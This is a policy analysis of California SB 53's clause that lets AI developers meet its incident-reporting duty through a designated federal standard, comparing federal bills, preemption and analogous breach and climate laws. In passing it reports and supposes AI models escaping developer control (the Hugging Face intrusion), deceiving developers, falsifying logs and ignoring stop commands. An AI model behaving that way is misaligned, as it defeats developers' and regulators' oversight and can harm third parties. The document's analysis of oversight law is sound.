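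The company's declaration would not remove duties under other laws, such as a requirement to notify emergency officials of a chemical release. Federal alternatives usually exist to avoid duplicate paperwork, which is a weak reason to skip a phone call to the fire department. But the literal text leaves enough doubt about the 24-hour duty that OES should either refuse to designate a federal standard that has no emergency rule or state that the duty continues. A company should make the call in either case.

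### Switching routes during an incident

SB 53 does not set a minimum period for staying on the federal route, require notice before leaving it, or prohibit a company from switching after it has discovered an incident.

Company A could have revoked its declaration by sending OES a short letter on 3 June, before the 72 hours ran out and it failed to meet the federal standard. The ordinary rule would then have given it until 16 June, so its report on 11 June, if sent to OES, would have been on time. Without the letter, the same report would be unlawful because the 72-hour deadline had passed.

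The Attorney General could reply that a company's duty is fixed on the day it discovers the incident. The drafting gives this some support, because only paragraph (2)(A) ends deemed compliance when a company revokes its declaration. Paragraph (2)(B), which makes a missed federal standard a violation, has no end point. Read literally, paragraph (2)(B) would bind a company to the federal standard permanently once it had declared, which the Legislature almost certainly did not intend. A court might still use the difference to hold Company A to the 72-hour deadline for an incident it discovered before revoking.

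Revoking its declaration after the deadline should not help Company A, because by 5 June the company would already have violated SB 53, and revocation would change only its later duties.

A company could also switch from the state route to the federal one. Suppose OES had designated a federal standard that allows 20 days in exchange for a fuller report. A company on the state route discovers an incident on 1 June, realizes on 15 June that it will miss the state deadline the next day, and declares that it is taking the federal route. It could then claim to have until 21 June. The text does not clearly rule this out, although a judge might be unsympathetic to a company that declared only to avoid a deadline.

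These maneuvers would be easier if the date of discovery were in doubt. SB 53 does not define "discover," so Mondaq advises company lawyers to define it themselves, and a company could choose a definition that lets it argue it discovered an incident after changing routes. OES could prevent most of these maneuvers by stating in the designation that a declaration or revocation affects only incidents the company discovers afterward. A company might question OES's authority to add that condition, but the condition would be hard to challenge as unreasonable.

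### Whether the penalty applies

Section 22757.15 does not attach a civil penalty to every violation of SB 53. It applies only to large frontier developers, and only if they do one of the following:

- fail to publish or transmit a document that the act requires;
- make a false or misleading statement that section 22757.12 prohibits;
- fail to report an incident "as required by Section 22757.13";
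- fail to comply with their own frontier AI framework.

Failing to meet a federal standard violates the chapter, but it is not on the list. The closest item on the list is failure to report. The Attorney General would argue that subdivision (i) is part of section 22757.13, so a large developer that takes the federal route and reports a week late has not reported "as required" by that section.

The company would answer that only subdivision (c) requires a report, and that subdivision (i) offers another way to comply. It could add that legislators who wanted to penalize every violation of the chapter would have said so in the penalty section. The Attorney General probably has the better argument on a late or missing report, because the company chose to follow the federal deadline. But a judge would have some reason to hesitate before imposing a penalty of up to $1 million based on such indirect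 wording.

The penalty is even less likely to cover a federal standard's other requirements. Suppose the designated guidance calls for a follow-up report on the cause within 60 days, which California does not require. A company that reported the incident on time and never sent the follow-up would have failed to meet the standard, but it would be hard to say it had failed to report the incident.

The company's own framework may fill this gap, because it must describe how the company incorporates national standards. If the framework commits the company to following the federal guidance, then failing to send the follow-up is a failure to comply with the framework, which is expressly on the list. A large developer can thus make federal guidance enforceable in California today by promising in its framework to follow it, even if OES has never designated that guidance. Its lawyers may well prefer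 to avoid that commitment by writing that the company "considers" the guidance.

Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under section 22757.15 on either route, but California's Unfair Competition Law might apply to them. The November suit against OpenAI relies partly on that law, which prohibits unlawful business practices, and violating SB 53 is arguably one. SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law in place, so the Attorney General could ask for an injunction ordering a smaller developer to meet the federal standard it had chosen. No court has decided whether the law allows this, and a developer would object that the Legislature deliberately left smaller companies out of the penalty section.

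### What California would stop seeing

The Attorney General can enforce a federal standard only if the state finds out that a company missed it. Company A's late report would be in a federal agency's files, with the date on it, but California would have no routine way of learning that the report existed. The federal route would therefore give the state a deadline it can enforce but make it harder to check whether companies meet it.

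The reports are also useful beyond enforcement. The California State Assembly described the reporting system as a way to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". On the state route, incident reports go to OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The state has expanded the center's role as its hub for cyber threat intelligence, according to an August release from the Governor of California (2026). If an AI agent attacked a water utility, the center's staff could compare the developer's report with what other utilities were seeing. If the developer had chosen the federal route, the staff might not receive a report from it.

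The annual report would omit incidents reported through the federal route, because it covers only incidents that OES has reviewed since the previous report. The federal route will not affect the first report, due on 1 January 2027, because no company can have used the route by then. Later reports could be misleading. Suppose developers had 12 critical safety incidents in 2028, eight of them at companies on the federal route. OES would be notified of only four. A legislator who compared the annual report on those four with a 2027 edition that covered 12 might conclude that AI had become much safer.

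OES could reduce the confusion by publishing how many companies had declared that they would use the federal route. It could also include incidents from that route that it learned about in other ways, since the annual report covers incidents OES has reviewed, whether or not the developer reported them to the state. But the data is anonymized and aggregated, so readers could not work out which companies were missing.

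The state may send its reports to the federal government, but SB 53 does not provide for the federal government to send reports to the state, and California could not order a federal agency to share them. OES has some leverage before it designates a federal standard, because it "may" refuse to designate even an equivalent one. It could wait until the federal agency had agreed in writing to pass on copies. It would have much less leverage afterward, since subdivision (j) would not let it revoke the designation just because the agency stopped sharing reports.

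A sharing agreement might also be hard to obtain. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing how companies report incidents to federal officials. A process designed by defense officials could produce reports that a state emergency agency is not allowed to read.

### What the state would still learn

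Members of the public can report incidents through the same Cal OES portal, whichever route the developer has chosen. These reports are most useful when the incident has an outside victim. In the Hugging Face case, according to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Hugging Face was therefore better placed than OpenAI to report the incident promptly. But Cal OES does not have to review reports from the public, and the public is unlikely to know about a model that deceives its developer inside the company.

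Whistleblowers can tell the Attorney General about such cases, but they are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A company that promptly sent its report to the federal government would not have violated SB 53, so an employee who told California about the incident would be protected only on the second ground. The whistleblower rules are therefore a decent check on a company that hides an incident from everyone, but a poor replacement for reports that a company has lawfully sent elsewhere.

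The Attorney General must publish a separate annual report on whistleblower disclosures, also starting on 1 January 2027, and the federal route would not change that requirement. In its suit against OpenAI, the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on employee disclosures.

Large frontier developers would also still have to send OES summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. Because the summaries describe risks, a company could write an accurate one without mentioning a particular incident. But if a model had falsified logs in April and the company's July summary described its internal risks as fully under control, the summary might violate SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements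 about catastrophic risk.

Voluntary disclosure helps somewhat. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September and promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The article also said that AI firms had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

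The Attorney General can also use subpoenas, but the OpenAI case suggests that they are slow and that a company can resist them. An investigator also has to know roughly what to ask for. The November recommendations might eventually provide something better. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organizations would test models and give state regulators their unredacted findings. That would need new legislation, and an auditor could find a weakness in a model without learning of an incident.

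### One report or two

The federal route would save little paperwork, because California's report has only four required items. A single report would help more in the first days after an incident, when engineers are still working out what happened. Filing two reports would interrupt them more often, because lawyers would have to compare the event with two definitions, track two deadlines and try to keep two statements consistent.

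A federal agency might also do more with the information, such as comparing an incident with classified intelligence and warning developers and utilities across the country. SB 53 requires OES to review reports but does not expressly empower it to investigate them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone independently investigates incidents or uses them to improve safety across the industry. It cites the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI reported the intrusion to European Union authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The public could benefit more from a report to a federal agency than from the same report to OES if the federal agency had investigators and OES had only a portal for receiving reports.

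Much of this argument supports a single standard, with one set of definitions and one deadline, but it gives no reason for only one government to receive the report. Sending OES a copy of the federal form would take a few minutes and require no new legal analysis.

The state has good reasons to want the copy. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as giving government bodies the means to check companies' claims about risk. California could not do much checking without incident reports. For example, a large developer must follow its own published procedures for responding to critical safety incidents, but the state could not tell whether it had done so if it did not know about the incident. The Carnegie report also expresses hope that California's experience will inform federal policy, and the state would have less experience to offer if the most useful records were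 already in Washington. The report lists ensuring that "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government" among the tasks ahead for California.

A company on the federal route could voluntarily send OES a copy of its report. The public records exemption covers reports submitted "pursuant to this section", which probably includes such a copy, since the portal exists under the same section and accepts voluntary reports. A company that no longer had to report to the state might still worry about confidentiality, but OES could remove the doubt by confirming that the exemption applies.

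Requiring the copy would be harder. OES could try to make it a condition of using the federal route, but subdivision (i) asks a company only to declare its intent and then meet the federal standard. The Office of Administrative Law might find that the extra condition conflicts with the statute. Legislators could add the requirement in one sentence. They may have an opportunity soon, since Governor-elect Becerra has pledged to move quickly on AI safety legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America.

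The copy would matter more under a wider reporting duty. SB 53 now covers so few incidents that California might lose only a handful of reports a year to the federal route. If legislators expanded the duty as the governor has proposed and a federal agency later matched the new standard, a declaration by one company with as many losses of control as OpenAI could keep dozens of incidents out of the state's records.

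## Federal reporting rules and proposals, measured against the clause

As of early December 2026, OES probably has no federal document it could properly designate. Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, and the executive branch has relied mostly on voluntary agreements. The closest match to SB 53 is a House bill, but its original version would probably have overridden California's reporting duty.

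Many of the candidates fail subdivision (h) because they have no standard for reporting incidents at all.

### CIRCIA and cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has a reporting standard. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from CAISI) to make companies in sectors such as energy, water and information technology report substantial cyber incidents. They would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

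The duty does not begin until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version, and then aimed for May 2026. In mid-June, Khan (2026) wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years after CIRCIA passed.

Even a finished CIRCIA rule would almost certainly fail the condition about purpose. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to give the government more information about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Like the hypothetical hospital rule discussed earlier, the rule would cover some AI incidents without being intended to.

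CIRCIA's coverage is also a poor fit. It could require an AI company to report a theft of model weights that hurt nobody, which SB 53 does not. But it places the duty to report on the organization that was attacked. In the Hugging Face case, Hugging Face would have had to report the intrusion, if the rule covered it, and OpenAI would have had to report at most the damage to its own systems. If a model ignored commands to stop and burned a worker, that would ordinarily not be a cyber incident.

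### CAISI, the White House accord and other executive measures

CAISI tests models before companies release them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover evaluations of what a model can do and what that means for national security. The paper does not describe any duty to report accidents.

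The White House's June 2026 executive order has the same gap. CSIS reports that officials had considered making companies prove that powerful models were safe before release, but the final order created only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access.

CAISI could still produce a short guidance document that OES could designate, provided it stated which incidents to report, how soon and to whom, and that its purpose was to detect catastrophic risk. The hard part would be defining the incidents. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and that OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop one with the companies being measured. Those companies would have an interest in a narrow definition.

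In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. These practices would qualify only if they contain a reporting standard of this kind.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its reported terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026; Forbes, *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*, 2026). They do not include a standard for reporting incidents. This is a bigger problem under the clause than the accord being voluntary, which would not disqualify it on its own.

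The White House's Super Intelligence Force came closer to a federal reporting rule in October, when it demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents. But OES needs a document to compare with SB 53, and a demand that does not define an incident would be hard to compare. The process that Emil Michael is designing at the Department of War might produce such a document. It would be a realistic candidate because it would not need a vote in Congress, but a process built around national security could easily leave out an accident that injures a worker at a chemical plant. If the document were classified, developers and the public could not properly comment on designating it because they could not read it.

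### Bills on testing and investigation

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and Congress has not enacted it. The bill would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and bar developers of the largest models from deploying them without taking part. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill would easily meet the condition about purpose because it aims, in part, to gather data on dangers such as loss of control. But officials would gather the data through tests and requests for information, and developers would have no duty to report an incident within a set time. The bill would therefore not qualify even if it became law.

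Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes a newer proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 18 November. The act would create a board at CISA to examine major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. The board would choose its cases by majority vote and would have no regulatory or enforcement authority. The proposal partly addresses GovAI's concern that nobody reliably investigates AI incidents independently. As described, though, it does not require developers to report incidents, so the board would have to learn of them some other way.

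Judging by its title, the AI Incident Reporting Act seems a better candidate. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists a single Republican sponsor, referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, and no later action. Whether the bill could qualify would depend on whether its definition of an incident resembled California's.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these proposals that clearly sets a reporting standard for the incidents SB 53 covers. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Trahan's office published a statement calling a system's breakout from its developer's testing environment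 "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) draws heavily on California's SB 53. It uses the same 10^26 computing threshold, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but it drops the injury requirement from two of them.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
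|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Report if death or bodily injury results | Report any unauthorized access, change or copying |
| Loss of control | Report if death or bodily injury results | Report any loss of control |
| Deception of the developer | Report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
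| Emergency deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |
| Recipient | OES | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million per violation per day, all frontier developers |

Under this bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that term. The bill may even be too broad. If an employee opened a file of model weights without permission, that would count as "unauthorized access", and the company would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

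If the bill became law and left SB 53 in place, OES could comfortably find it stricter overall, despite two small shortfalls. If an engineer first suspected an incident on 1 March but the company lacked enough facts for a reasonable belief until 15 March, the federal report would be due on 18 March. If California counted from the first suspicion, its report would be due on 16 March. In the chemical plant example, a call to the fire department could satisfy California's emergency rule but not the federal one, which requires a report to law enforcement. Neither difference seems large enough to outweigh the bill's wider coverage and much shorter usual deadline.

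The bill would also ease the concern that the federal route would leave California without reports, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. They could then sue under the federal act, except over violations that the US Attorney General was already suing about. In California, the reports would go to the state Attorney General rather than to OES's cybersecurity center. The opt-in depends on federal regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so a reluctant official could delay it.

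A designation could later become invalid because the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation, though not lower it. If the threshold rose to 10^27 operations, a developer training a model with 5 × 10^26 would still have to report in California but not to the federal government, and OES would have to decide whether the standards were still equivalent.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. One of them, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

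On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill, but not the text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any version that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

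### The candidates compared

| Measure | Binding? | Incidents covered | Deadline | Recipient | Likely result under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Yes, once a final rule takes effect | Substantial cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies | 72 hours | CISA | Fails on purpose, and probably on coverage |
| CAISI agreements | No | None | None | None | Fails, with no reporting standard |
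| October 2026 incident practices | No | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Fails unless the text states a reporting standard |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Unclear | Incidents involving a developer's models, undefined | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Cannot qualify without a published document |
| White House accord | No | None reported | None reported | None reported | Fails, with no reported standard |
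| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not law | None | None | None | Would fail if enacted |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Not law | Major cyber incidents that the board selects | None reported | None reported | Would fail if enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not law | All four of California's kinds, two of them more broadly | 72 hours | Commerce Department | Would qualify if enacted, unless it preempted SB 53 |
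| FRONTIER Act, November summary | Not law | Reportedly broader than in July | Not published in full | Not published in full | Would probably qualify if enacted |

### What preemption would change

A designation lets California accept a federal standard after checking it. Preemption would remove the choice, and the equivalence test would go with it.

If Congress required developers to report deaths within 30 days and barred states from imposing their own reporting duties, California could not enforce SB 53's reporting duty. OES could not designate the federal law, because it is plainly weaker than SB 53, but companies would not need a designation or have to declare anything to OES. A company that missed the 30-day deadline would violate only federal law, so California's Attorney General could not sue under SB 53.

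A state law can stay in force when a federal law covers the same subject. Congress can expressly preempt state law. If it doesn't, courts mainly ask whether a company could comply with both laws and whether the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A developer can usually file two reports, so a federal reporting law that did not address preemption would probably leave SB 53 in force, which is the situation the equivalence clause is designed for.

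### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and broadband networks, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. If the FCC adopted a standard that covered safety incidents, that standard could in theory be a candidate for designation. But the FCC would be claiming to override SB 53, so California would have more reason to challenge the agency's authority in court than to designate its standard. It is doubtful that Congress gave a communications regulator power over how companies report AI accidents.

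The FCC does not appear to have got that far. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the main federal attempts to override state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed the statement. In July, it asked for comments on the view that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act where the state law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

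Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws and that the Federal Trade Commission has no authority to preempt them. He is right that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. An agency can preempt one only by using power that Congress has given it. The commission could reply that it is describing what federal law already does. That is a weak argument against SB 53's reporting duty, because a company can report a model's loss of control to OES and still obey consumer protection law.

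Federal pressure can still affect state laws without preempting them. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have made large developers report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, the same deadline as SB 53's. The White House called it "an unfixable bill" in a letter to the State Senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Other factors may have contributed in both states. But the letter suggests that this administration would not willingly write a federal standard as strict as California's, or at least would not have before the July attack.

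### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress has come close to preempting state AI laws more than once. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

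The Great American AI Act draft followed in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The three-year preemption covered state rules on how companies build models, but not rules on how people use them. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it.

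The FRONTIER Act dealt with preemption separately and more narrowly. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. States could keep general laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, on which the state's suit against OpenAI partly relies.

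The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state adds after the federal act passes. SB 53's existing duty would then survive, OES could designate the FRONTIER Act, and companies could file a single federal report, but California could not adopt the 48-hour deadline or the wider loss-of-control reporting that the state recommended in November. "New" could also mean anything beyond what federal law requires, which would end SB 53's reporting duty. Trahan's office evidently intended something like the second reading, because its summary lists SB 53 among the statutes the clause targets. Saxena reported that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

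Timing could also leave a gap in reporting. The July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a way to receive reports. If preemption took effect on the day the bill became law, developers might have nowhere to file ordinary incident reports for six months, though they would still have to tell law enforcement about emergencies. Khan identified this risk in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, which would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt them. She warned that Congress might override working state laws before the federal replacement was ready.

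Trahan's November summary switches to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. SB 53's present reporting duty might not survive, because its longer deadline and its injury requirements make it look weaker than either version of the FRONTIER Act.

California could fix that by enacting the November recommendations, but the comparison might still be difficult. A state law with a 48-hour deadline would require faster reporting than a federal 72-hour rule, but it would cover less if it still required an injury before companies reported stolen weights. A court would have to decide whether a law that is stronger on one element and weaker on another is "more protective". OES would face almost the same problem in applying "substantially equivalent". The large difference is that OES, a state agency, would measure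 the federal rule against California's, while under a federal floor somebody else would measure California's rule against the federal one. Broadband Breakfast noted that it is still unclear who that would be.

The November elections made a floor more likely than a ceiling. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and they could not override a Trump veto alone if he considered a bill too strict. A compromise might therefore restore some of the preemption that Trahan has removed, especially since companies want it and might accept stronger reporting rules in return.

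### The case for one national standard

Industry's best argument for a national standard is that AI models operate across state lines. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said the real question was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that inconsistent state rules are particularly expensive for small businesses and could lead some services to leave certain states.

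CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but most AI bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Only three of the six state frontier-model bills that CSIS compared have become law, in California, New York and Illinois.

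The argument about small businesses is weak for incident reporting, since Khan counts only about five frontier labs. A company facing a 15-day deadline in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York can meet both by reporting within 72 hours, so the different deadlines don't force it to break one law to obey the other. Schruers's example of conflicting laws was age verification, where a requirement to check a user's age can clash with a rule against keeping the data needed to do it.

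Separate reports still mean extra work, and every new state law would add another definition to check. A single federal duty would be simpler if it were strong enough. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts part of this argument. He told the same panel that states should keep control of issues such as deepfakes and children's safety, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks SB 53 covers. He objected to freezing state law in the meantime, because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

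Butler proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. This would work much like the equivalence clause, but at the national level. It would also be harder to negotiate, because a bill that takes the strictest element from each state would be stricter than any single state's law.

### Whether SB 53 would be good enough

Like industry, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safety rules, objects to using SB 53 as the national standard, but for almost the opposite reason. It calls the law "a good first step" but says it would be "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, and it does not require those commitments to be adequate. It also gives no agency the power to act in an emergency.

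The group's other objection, about keeping the law up to date, bears most directly on incident reporting. California's Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend SB 53 fairly easily, while Congress can take years to change a law even when there is general agreement. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which developers are covered and which incidents they must report.

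OES could designate a federal law that copied SB 53's reporting section, no matter how poor a national standard the group thought it was. This would do little harm if the federal law did not preempt California's, because the Legislature could still strengthen the state duty. With preemption, California could not go beyond what Congress had copied.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act addresses much of the criticism. It would require yearly independent audits for large developers, set minimum requirements for their safety frameworks, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also saw flaws to fix. The bill does less on updating. The Under Secretary could ask for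 more information in each report, but the bill fixes the four kinds of incident, and the computing threshold could only be raised.

The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the argument about updating. If Congress had enacted SB 53's text as a preemptive national law in January 2026, OpenAI would ordinarily have had no legal duty to report the attack in July. California published a plan to close the gap within four months, but preemption would have barred it from carrying out the reporting part. Congress also responded with the July bill, which would cover such an attack but had not reached the House floor by early December.

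## How similar clauses have worked in other laws

No one has experience with SB 53's federal route yet. Older laws on data breaches, cyberattacks and corporate climate reports defer to outside rules in similar ways. New York and Illinois have also written equivalence clauses for AI incident reports, whose wording differs from California's on some important points.

### Data breaches at hospitals

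California's data-breach law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, makes businesses notify residents whose unencrypted personal information has been stolen. Subdivision (d) requires the letter to have the title "Notice of Data Breach", prescribed headings such as "What Happened?" and type no smaller than 10-point. Hospitals and health insurers must also send letters under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Subdivision (e), as it appears in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), treats them as meeting the state's requirements for the letter if they have "complied completely" with a specific section of a federal health technology act.

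The Legislature made this comparison itself, so no agency has to decide whether the federal rule is good enough. The deference applies only to the letter itself. The same subdivision preserves every other duty in the section, including the state's deadline and the duty to send the Attorney General a sample copy if more than 500 residents receive the letter. The law firm Pillsbury says the state has required that copy since 2012.

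The limit became more important in 2026. Arbatman's *California data breach law tightens with 30-day deadline, raises stakes for companies* explains that California previously required notice "without unreasonable delay", but since 1 January 2026 businesses have had 30 calendar days. The sample copy is now due within 15 days of notifying consumers.

Suppose a hospital discovered on 1 March 2026 that someone had stolen patients' records. HIPAA would have given it until 30 April to notify the patients, but California required notice by 31 March. Subdivision (e) let the hospital use the federal format but not the federal deadline. If it had covered timing too, the 2026 amendment would have shortened the deadline for banks and shops but left hospitals with 60 days.

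Hospitals still have to track several breach laws. A member guide from the California Hospital Association (2022) lists three: section 1798.82, a state law for licensed health facilities, and HIPAA. State health regulations require a report to the Department of Public Health within 15 business days of detecting a breach, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, whereas HIPAA allows up to 60 days to notify regulators of a breach affecting more than 500 patients. The deference therefore saves hospitals from writing two versions of one letter but does little else for them, which would disappoint a company hoping for one report and one deadline.

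The analogy between breach notification and SB 53 is weak in two respects. The Legislature could read the federal provision before deferring to it, while OES will have to judge documents that mostly don't exist yet. Breach letters also go to everyone affected, so the state would probably hear about a large breach even if it didn't receive its own copy, but a confidential report about an AI model that deceived its developer might never leave the federal agency that received it.

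If Congress repealed the federal rule on letters, hospitals would presumably return to the state's format. The state would lose very little, because its deadline and its copy of the letter never depended on federal law.

### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

Under CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting cyberattacks, a company need not report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, if a law, regulation or contract requires it to report "substantially similar information to another Federal agency within a substantially similar timeframe" (6 U.S.C. § 681b). CIRCIA's main duties have not taken effect because there is no final rule yet.

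The phrase resembles SB 53's "substantially equivalent", but it applies to the information and the timing separately. OES might accept a 20-day deadline if the report were much fuller, as in the earlier example. CISA would have less room to do this, because even a detailed report would have to arrive within a similar time.

The exception also applies only to reports that a company is required to make. A company that voluntarily followed another agency's guidance would still have to report to CISA. SB 53 accepts guidance but makes it enforceable against any company that chooses it.

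CIRCIA's main protection is that the exception applies only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way to share reports. The neighboring section 681g, reproduced by FindLaw, requires any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to pass it to CISA as soon as possible and within 24 hours. The agreements must also require agencies to share reports within CIRCIA's overall timeline. If CIRCIA's limit was 72 hours and a pipeline company reported an attack to its usual regulator 70 hours after identifying it, the regulator might have only two hours to pass the report on.

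CISA may still ask the company about a report it received through another agency. A company that learns something new must send a supplemental report, and that report must go to CISA unless it also meets the conditions for the exception.

Both the exception and the duty to share depend on the final rule, so neither has operated yet. No one knows whether agencies would sign the agreements promptly or meet the 24-hour limit. If they were slow to sign, companies would have to keep filing two reports, but CISA would lose no information.

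CIRCIA deals with the repeal of another agency's rule more simply than SB 53 does. Its exception covers only a company "required" to report elsewhere, so if the other agency repealed its rule, the company would have to report to CISA again, without CISA having to revoke anything first.

California cannot copy the whole arrangement, because its Legislature, unlike Congress, cannot order federal agencies to share reports. It could copy the condition by letting OES designate a federal document only after the agency has agreed to share its reports. OES would still have no power over the agency, but companies would have a reason to press it to agree. OES may already insist on such an agreement, but SB 53 does not require it to.

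### Climate reports and the SEC's abandoned rule

California's two climate-disclosure laws, passed in 2023, let companies submit reports they prepare for other governments. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions every year. The law, in Section 38532 of the Health and Safety Code, lets them submit reports prepared under other national or international rules, including federal ones, "as long as those reports satisfy all of the requirements of this section".

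California's SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks. Companies can meet this requirement with a report prepared under another government's law, a stock exchange's rules or a voluntary framework, if the disclosures are consistent with the state's requirements.

Neither SB 253 nor SB 261 requires an official to designate the outside standard before a company uses it. A company decides which report to use and risks a penalty if the report falls short. The state still has access to the information because SB 253 requires companies to submit their reports and make them public, and SB 261 requires them to post theirs on their websites.

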